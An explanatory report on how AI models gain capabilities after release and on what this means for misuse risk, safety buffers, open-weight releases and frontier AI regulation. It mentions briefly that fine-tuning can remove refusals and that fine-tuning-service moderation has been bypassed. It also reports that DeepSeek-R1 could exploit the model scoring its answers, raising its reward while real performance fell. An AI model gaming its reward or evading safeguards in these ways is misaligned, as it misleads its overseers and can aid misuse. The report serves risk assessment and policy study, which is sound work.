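# Unlocking latent capabilities in AI models and sharing them: misuse risk and the regulation of frontier systems

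## How a released model can gain capabilities later

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. It can become more capable after release. Someone may train it further, find a better way to phrase requests, connect it to tools or let it run for longer, and it then succeeds at tasks it used to fail. A *latent capability* is an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use or standard tests but that people can bring out with modest further effort. *Elicitation* is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of, and a *post-training enhancement* is any technique that improves a model after its initial training at a small fraction of that training's cost.

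Most improvements made after release are welcome, such as those that make a general model competent at legal drafting or able to work in a minority language. But developers rely heavily on pre-release tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and those results become outdated if a dangerous ability appears later.

### Training, fine-tuning, scaffolds and inference scaling

A modern model is a network of simple processing units, and its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips,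 and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, but improving an existing model is far cheaper.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, selected set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples from the relevant field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics or code, no human has to grade them. Distillation is an inexpensive variant that trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

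A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps without changing its weights. A language model on its own writes a piece of code and stops, but a scaffold can run the code, return the error message and prompt the model to try again, so the same model can fix some of its own mistakes.

Inference scaling means using more computation when a model is run, through longer reasoning or more attempts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts often fail in the same way, so the gain is usually smaller. Without such a program, the user also has no good way to choose among the fifty answers.

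### Old ability, new ability and willingness

When a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the model may already have had the ability but shown it too rarely for anyone to notice, or the training may have taught it something it could not do at all. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the original model many attempts. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that original models catch up with their further-trained versions when given enough attempts, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) presents a counterexample. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter), could not fully solve any puzzle in a harmless family called Manufactoria-HAS, even with 128 attempts at each. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 training puzzles, it solved all 100 test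 puzzles.

The two findings may both be right, because a model can have the parts of a skill without the whole. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes how Yuan and colleagues trained models on separate functions *f* and *g* but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Later reinforcement learning helped the models acquire the combination. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that already had the component skills found solutions under reinforcement learning that its earlier version did not find in many attempts. Another model, which had memorised whole answers, only became more reliable, and its earlier version matched it within 32 attempts. However, in work by Qin and colleagues, also covered in *Primitives and Paths*, weak planning still prevented models from solving the more novel problems.

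On the Manufactoria puzzles, zero successes in 128 attempts gave no indication of what a modest amount of further training would do. This is a problem for anyone who tests a model before release, because such a result looks like strong evidence that the model can't do the task.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses a question scores nothing on it even if it knows the answer. Removing the refusals can therefore look like a gain in ability when only the model's behaviour has changed. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test both a version without safeguards, which refuses nothing, and the version released to the public.

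| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Likely safe, whether as a service or as open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May still be safe, but stronger successors need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Restricted service may be safe; open weights are not |
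| Dangerous ability | Often complies | No deployment until the safeguards improve |

The same authors caution that, for the top row, a clean test result only sets a lower bound on the risk, because testers cannot always bring out everything a model can do. With open weights, someone fine-tuning the model can also change its ability and willingness at the same time.

### What people share, and what it takes to use it

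Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without repeating the training. They need only the hardware, which for small models may be a portable device. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so misuse at the frontier is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* was written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI.

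People who obtain a released model differ in how much they can change it. Ordinary users run what they find without altering the weights, skilled developers work with a single machine, professional teams can do full fine-tuning, and some actors have resources comparable to those of the model's developer. The difficult modification only has to be done once, because a professional team can publish the modified model for ordinary users to download and run.

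A training recipe, meaning a method together with the data it needs, is more demanding to use because the user must have a suitable model, chips to train on and the skill to run the training. But the same recipe may work on several models, including ones released later, and it can remain available after the model it produced is withdrawn. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on outputs from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. The researchers took the resulting model, Alpaca, offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions for reproducing it stayed on GitHub.

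Scaffolds require the least hardware. They are ordinary software, and a competent programmer can connect one to a *closed model*, which users can reach only through a service run by its developer or an authorised host. When a better model appears, the programmer can often swap it in. However, a misuser's requests to a closed model all pass through the provider's computers, where the provider can watch for abuse and close the account.

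### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But determined users can find the model elsewhere, or may already have a copy. Copies can spread quickly even without a public release. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites within a week. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone install it.

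With a closed model, the developer can rerun the safety tests when a new technique appears, then tighten the filters, switch off customer fine-tuning or withdraw the model. But these controls are imperfect. Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the moderation on fine-tuning services. Thieves may take the weights, and distillation can carry some of a closed model's abilities into an open one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open release, says it is often unresolved whether current access controls bind the actors of greatest concern. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers also have strong commercial incentives against shutting down a model or pulling it from the market, even where they have the technical means.

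### The inability argument

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it is too weak to help with serious harm, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues call this an *inability argument*. The example below applies it to one type of harm, using invented scores on a test where 30% is the threshold for concern.

1. A model that scores below 30% on this test gives no meaningful help towards the harm.
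2. This model scores 8%, after a thorough attempt by the testers to raise its score.
3. It will stay below 30% for as long as people have access to it, including after they modify it.
4. So releasing it does not meaningfully raise the risk of this harm, even if someone strips out every safeguard.

The developer publishes the weights. Some months later somebody shares a fine-tuning method, other people apply it, and the model scores 35%. This doesn't affect premise 1, and premise 2 is still a true record of what the testers found. But premise 3 is false, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The conclusion might still be true for another reason, perhaps because rival models already score 35%, but the developer would have to argue for that separately. This comparison with rival models is central to the dispute over open weights.

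Pre-release tests bear directly only on premise 2, so premise 3 is easy to leave unstated. Even for premise 2, tests give stronger evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. For example, CFG's *Unexpected capabilities*, an explainer for policymakers, says that one lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, while a hundred honest answers establish only that it did not lie in those situations.

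*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, states the premise that a model will stay below a dangerous level of ability after release, and offers developers two ways to support it. They can keep testing the model after release, or they can show a large margin between its present ability and the dangerous level. Further testing only helps if the weights are secure, because otherwise a developer who discovers a danger can't recall or fix the copies other people hold. The guide's fallback for more capable models, a *control argument* (the model could do harm, but the safeguards prevent it), also requires secure weights. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to make sure the margin is large enough before release.

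A *safety buffer* is a margin that triggers safeguards below the level judged dangerous, to allow for later improvement. In the example, the model's score rose by 27 points, to about 4.4 times its original value. A developer who had allowed for a gain of 20 points would have set the trigger at 10%, and the model would have passed. Allowing for a fivefold gain would have set it at 6%, and the model would have triggered safeguards. Setting the buffer requires a forecast of future gains, and researchers have tried to measure their typical size. Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, rather than the model as released.

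### Gains where models are weak

AI abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "jagged" because the same systems do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. There are reasons to worry more about later gains in a *weak area*, a kind of task on which current models still perform poorly, than in an area of strength. One is that developers' decisions about when to build safeguards can depend on what a model can already do. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes it, crossing a defined capability threshold triggers stronger evaluations, deployment safeguards and security. A model far below the threshold triggers none of these. Testers also have little reason to write demanding tests for something every model fails, and defenders have little reason to prepare for help that attackers cannot yet get.

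Tse and colleagues pay particular attention to *bottleneck capabilities*, the ones that most directly determine whether someone can bring about a given harm. Improving a model's weakest capability can raise its overall success rate much more than improving one that is already strong. Suppose a project has five necessary, independent steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 8% of the time (these numbers are invented). It completes the whole project in about 5% of attempts. Raising one of the strong steps to 100% increases that to just under 6%, while raising the weak step to 35% increases it to about 23%.

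Sceptics can fairly reply that a large relative improvement may still leave a model of little use to an attacker. In the same calculation, if two of the five steps have an 8% success rate, raising one of them to 35% increases overall success more than fourfold, but only from about 0.5% to 2%. *Safety Cases* gives GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An announcement that a method has doubled or tripled performance in a weak area is therefore of very little use without the absolute score and some idea of what else an attacker would need. The improvement also helps an attacker less if they can already do the weak step unaided.

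### Frontier AI Regulation, 2023

The proposal that regulators should plan for later gains goes back at least to Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They called modifications to a model after its initial deployment *post-deployment enhancements*, and warned that these could cause jumps in capability that nobody had accounted for. The known techniques they listed, which now look modest, were fine-tuning, asking a model to reason step by step, giving it tools such as a calculator or a search engine, using models to search for better prompts, and building models into larger programs.

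They wanted release decisions to account for possible enhancements. A model could be judged to pose no severe risk only if severe harm remained extremely unlikely "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer might restrict the transfer of weights to high-risk parties and watch for new techniques for, say, 12 months before relaxing the restrictions. For models already in use, they suggested lighter risk assessments at regular intervals, such as every three months, and the legal and technical ability to roll a model back at short notice. In a footnote, they conceded that updating restrictions this way may only be possible if the model has not already proliferated.

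They also worried that such rules might slow useful innovation or entrench the largest companies, and noted that the scheme partly assumed highly capable models would continue to need large resources to develop.

Later work addressed the problem but did not settle it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) still listed how to treat post-deployment enhancements as an open question. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that legal thresholds based on training computation are a useful first screen but do not govern what happens to a model after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety policies, gave one developer's policy 25% for how it factors post-training enhancements into capability assessments. The reviewers commended the developer for considering that automated AI research might produce unexpected gains, and asked for more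 detail on how it accounts for them.

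## Two attempts to measure the gain from later improvements

Past improvements are the obvious guide to how large a safety buffer should be, but they are measured in units that can't be compared directly. Ten extra points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller step than ten extra points on a general-knowledge quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, applied it to techniques from the research literature, and found large gains in almost every case. In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measured more directly how far one model, GPT-4, had improved since pre-training. It found that most of the gain had already happened before its own staff started work.

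### Compute-equivalent gain

Developers can reliably improve a model by training it with more computation, but this is expensive. Davidson and colleagues measure an enhancement by how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call this the *compute-equivalent gain* and calculate it in four steps.

1. Train a model with an amount of computation *C* and measure its performance *p* on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
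2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, *p\**.
3. Estimate *C′*, the amount of training computation that would reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves performance on this benchmark as much as using five times the training computation would. The method assumes that developers use computation efficiently, so that *C* is the least that would reach *p*. In practice they often don't, and this affects the estimated gain.

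Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights), illustrates the calculation. Its makers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and no tools, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer's training took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and GPT-3's took 3.1 × 10²³, about 20 times as much. The fine-tuning added about 0.1% to Toolformer's total. Because Toolformer beat GPT-3, *C′* must be larger than GPT-3's training computation, so the gain is more than 20, though nobody knows how much more.

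The same model's gain is very different on other tests. On question answering, the model beat OPT, which was trained with about 7 times as much computation, so the gain is above 7. On translation, it did no better than before even though it could use a translation tool, so the gain is 1.

Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five types. The table has one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computation per use |
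| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: the prompt leads the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS: an agent explores several courses of action and learns from failures | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
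| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | A small model trains on detailed explanations from a larger one | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time cost was usually under 1% of the original training cost and sometimes under 0.01%. They estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. These figures leave out labour. One technique, which trained a model to check each step of a mathematical solution, needed almost no computation but 800,000 human judgements. At five seconds each, that is more than a thousand hours of work.

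### Why the gains may be too high

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They searched other people's papers for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. This mostly gives lower bounds, but the way results were selected pushes the figures up. Where a benchmark offered several such pairs, they normally kept the one with the highest gain. The original researchers had also chosen which benchmarks to report, and may have picked ones on which their methods did well.

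The ratio can also be enormous when extra training barely helps on a test. Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, generated many answers to each problem and submitted the most common one. A simple extrapolation gives it a gain of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible. With scaffolds, the ratio often has no meaning. No amount of training will let a language model that can't run commands finish a task that requires them, so there is no *C′* to estimate.

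They also checked their figure of 9 for chain of thought, which came from a family of Google models called PaLM. The largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, so extra computation looked less useful than it was, and the prompting technique looked better by comparison. When they repeated the estimate with models that they expected to be better trained, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the ratio meaningless. Part of the drop from 9 may come from the benchmarks, which involved less mathematics. Still, the same technique would need a very different safety buffer if its gain were 1.5 rather than 9.

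### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR avoided the conversion problem by running one model through the same tasks at successive stages of improvement. The 195 tasks fell into 12 families, including solving programming puzzles, repairing faulty servers, building small web services, answering difficult science questions and making rough numerical estimates. METR used *agents*, which are language models in scaffolds that let them choose an action, see the result and choose again.

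The baseline was GPT-4 after pre-training alone, which succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code, with a short demonstration in the prompt. In the same scaffold, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. The gain came from OpenAI's post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, among other things. METR says this gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both ran in METR's best scaffold.

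METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's version. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and handling images. It also trained a reward model, a second model that rates possible actions, on 8,947 human ratings. At each step the agent proposed eight actions and carried out the one with the highest rating. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, each with a margin of error of six points. The increase was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two figures are independent (a simplification, since both agents attempted the same tasks), the true gain could be between roughly zero and 16 points.

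METR tentatively concludes that it's hard to improve an agent dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned it for this kind of work. This makes sense because a raw model mostly continues text, and it may fail a task simply because it doesn't follow the format or act on the instruction. Post-training removes many of these failures at once. The remaining failures are mostly on tasks that are hard for the model, where a better prompt helps less.

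METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated what others could do:

- It could only fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. Someone with the weights could do much more, including the reinforcement learning in later recipes for reasoning models.
- It left out many obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations.
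- Its tasks were not mainly about dangerous abilities. OpenAI had probably already improved GPT-4 on ordinary assistant work, and there may be more easy gains left in areas that OpenAI had not worked on.

The last point is the most serious for misuse, because it means the measurement is least informative about the weak areas where a late gain would do the most damage.

The measured gains may also be too high. METR chose tasks of a difficulty likely to separate these agents from one another, and for some families it first checked that an agent could solve at least one task. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. With more effort, the 5% would probably have been higher and OpenAI's contribution smaller.

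### Newer scaffolds

GPT-4 is an old model, and companies have since put a lot of work into scaffolds for their own systems. In February 2026 METR published a note on whether two of these scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, beat the general-purpose ones METR uses in its tests. METR compared them by time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

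Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed the scaffold METR compared it with. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With the model Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a very simple loop called ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. To check whether a limit on how much text Claude Code could process had held it back, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens (words or parts of words), but the result barely changed.

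METR's versions of Claude Code and Codex were rough, and they ran without a user, although people normally use both products interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though no one was there to respond. But if a specialised scaffold gave a large and general advantage, some of it should have appeared in these results.

### The ARC-AGI results

Results on the ARC-AGI benchmarks look very different. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that an open-source harness from Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%. (A harness is another name for a scaffold.)

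*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from three companies' models, which work from text, from pictures or by writing code. GPT-5.2 then reads the reasoning behind all the answers, in three separate runs, and the system submits the two answers with the most support.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
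| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, at extra-high reasoning | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| Land's system, with models from all three families | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land, an independent researcher, built the system over several months, using AI tools to help design and write it, and then published the code. The system scored 20 points higher than the best of these models working alone, at about 20 times the cost. In his records for the benchmark's public puzzles, at least one of the candidate answers was correct for 144 of 167 test grids, and the system got 128 right. So the underlying models could already produce most of the correct answers, at least occasionally, and much of the difficulty was in recognising them.

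The advantage didn't last long. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's newer model scored 90.4% on the same benchmark by itself. Land had predicted that the gap between such systems and single models would probably narrow as the models improved.

On ARC-AGI-3 the harness made an even larger difference. This benchmark puts the model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context (the text available to the model as it works). The second run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness,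 far more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard one.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely reason in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it. With these changes, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while writing a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score suggested, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the explanation.

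François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted part of the criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which are easy to confuse. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness; the fair comparison was with 62.7%.

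NVIDIA reports a still larger gain with its agent system AVO, which scored 100% on the public games using Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize had scored the same model at about 30%. NVIDIA warns that the two runs differed in too many ways to show how much of the gain came from AVO.

### When both pictures can be true

METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good, whereas ARC Prize compared a deliberately minimal harness with one that let Astra work as OpenAI had trained its models to work. A bad scaffold can hide much of a model's ability, while replacing a good scaffold with an elaborate one may add little. There was a sign of this in METR's 2024 experiment, where two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own simple scaffold with the same model.

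The measured gain also depends on how broad the test is. Land tuned his system for one kind of puzzle, and Davidson and colleagues found most of their largest gains on particular benchmarks. METR's 38% is an average over 12 families of tasks, so a technique that helped greatly with only one family would barely raise that average.

Some of the remaining disagreement is only about units, since the same result can be expressed as points on a test or as an equivalent increase in training computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5. On METR's tasks, moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added about 25 points, roughly as much as OpenAI's post-training did. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 25 points, METR's extra 8 points correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(8/25), or about 2. This conversion is rough because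 it rests on a guess about secret training runs, and the 8 points were not statistically significant. But the result is close to the gain of 1.2 to 2 that Davidson and colleagues found for chain of thought on better-trained models.

### Sizing the safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. METR also suggests a margin in its example evaluation protocol, to cover improvements that the developer might make before the next tests or that malicious or reckless outsiders might make, particularly if someone steals the weights. A developer can build in this margin by lowering the pass mark. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

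Suppose a score of 60% on some test marks the dangerous level, and each tenfold increase in training computation adds 25 points, as in the conversion above. An expected compute-equivalent gain of *G* then gives a buffer of 25 × log₁₀(*G*) points.

| Expected gain | Buffer | Safeguards start at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.5 points | 52.5% |
| 20 | 32.5 points | 27.5% |
| 400 (two separate gains of 20, multiplied) | 65 points | Below zero |

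A model that scores 40% could be released without safeguards under the small buffer but not under the large one. In the last row every model needs safeguards, even one that scores 0%, so the buffer no longer distinguishes between models. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined enhancements give much less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to say how much less. The straight-line relationship is also an assumption, and is least trustworthy near zero. For example, further training took one model from solving none of the Manufactoria puzzles to solving all of them.

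METR's results support something near the first row for a well-trained model that testers have run in a good scaffold, on tasks like those its developer trained it for. They give much less support for a small buffer in areas where the model is weak, or when outsiders will have the weights. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a poor argument for a large buffer, because testers could have run the model with its reasoning and memory intact before release, which would have been a better remedy. A buffer should cover only improvements that testers can't yet make.

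The buffer a developer needs depends on how the model is released. Davidson and colleagues think a smaller one may be enough if the developer monitors how customers use the model and can restrict dangerous enhancements. For published weights, the buffer has to cover every technique people will discover while the model is still worth using. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the compute-equivalent gain to forecast how fast such techniques improve. They produced very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that experiments were needed.

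## DeepSeek-R1, s1 and published recipes for reasoning

METR could add little to OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, but it could not try reinforcement learning because it had no access to the weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and its method for training the model with reinforcement learning. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI had shown in 2024, with a model called o1, that this brings large gains in mathematics and programming, but had not shared its method. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets people use, alter and redistribute it almost without restriction.

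### Training on answers that a computer can check

The training, which DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each training step went like this:

1. The model receives 32 problems, such as maths questions with a single correct answer or programming tasks with test cases, and writes 16 answers to each.
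2. A simple program rewards the correct answers. It compares the result with the known solution or runs the code on the test cases. It also gives a reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer.
3. For each answer, the training algorithm takes the reward, subtracts the average for the 16 answers to that problem and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
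4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. The model has to succeed occasionally for training to have correct answers to reinforce.

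DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant that DeepSeek had made from the same pre-trained model.

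| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 68.0% | 63.7% |

The largest gains came where a program could check answers quickly during training. Checking a software repair takes so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. For qualities such as helpfulness, DeepSeek used another model to score answers, and R1 could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. In one run the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

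DeepSeek estimates that the computation for R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data cost $294,000, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour. The estimate excludes the pre-training of V3-Base, but anyone who downloads a pre-trained model avoids that cost.

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper warns that users who get past the model's refusals could obtain dangerous plans, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning could undo the model's protections. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, similar to GPT-4o's, and higher when combined with a separate risk-control system, which someone running their own copy can leave out.

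### Smaller models trained on R1's data

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. About 600,000 of the examples contained reasoning. DeepSeek produced these by sampling several responses to each problem from an intermediate version of R1 and keeping the correct ones. The smaller models needed no reinforcement learning, since they only had to imitate the examples.

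The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for Alibaba's own instruction-following model of that size. Both were trained from the same pre-trained weights, which Alibaba had already released. The comparison isn't an exact before-and-after, because DeepSeek started from those weights rather than from the instruction-following model.

### s1 and its 1,000 examples

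In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest recipe that would work. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the Alibaba model that scored 26.7%. They collected 59,029 questions and selected 1,000, mostly hard ones with long solutions, in 50 subject areas. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking supplied the reasoning and the answers.

Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip, that is about $14, excluding the Gemini queries, the other experiments and labour.

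The recipe also includes *budget forcing*, which controls how long the model reasons. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software can block the end marker and add the word "Wait", so the model continues. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker early, and the model has to give its best answer so far. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" was added, it checked again and found three.

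| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B (800,000 examples) | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

AIME 2024 is a small test of 30 questions. Fine-tuning added seven correct answers, and budget forcing added two more. Budget forcing stops raising the score after about six extensions, and the model may start repeating itself.

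The choice of examples seems to have mattered a lot. A model trained on 1,000 questions picked only for variety scored 26.7% on AIME, no better than the original model. Training on all 59,000 questions took 394 chip-hours and did not clearly beat training on the chosen 1,000. The dataset was therefore probably the hardest part of the recipe to reproduce, and Muennighoff and colleagues published it along with the code and the weights. They later replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's and got a better model, s1.1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

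An ordinary test of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at its release would have shown it solving about a quarter of AIME problems. Within months, an afternoon on rented chips was enough to double that score. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned the same month that gains from reasoning would undermine laws that identify risky models by the scale of their pre-training.

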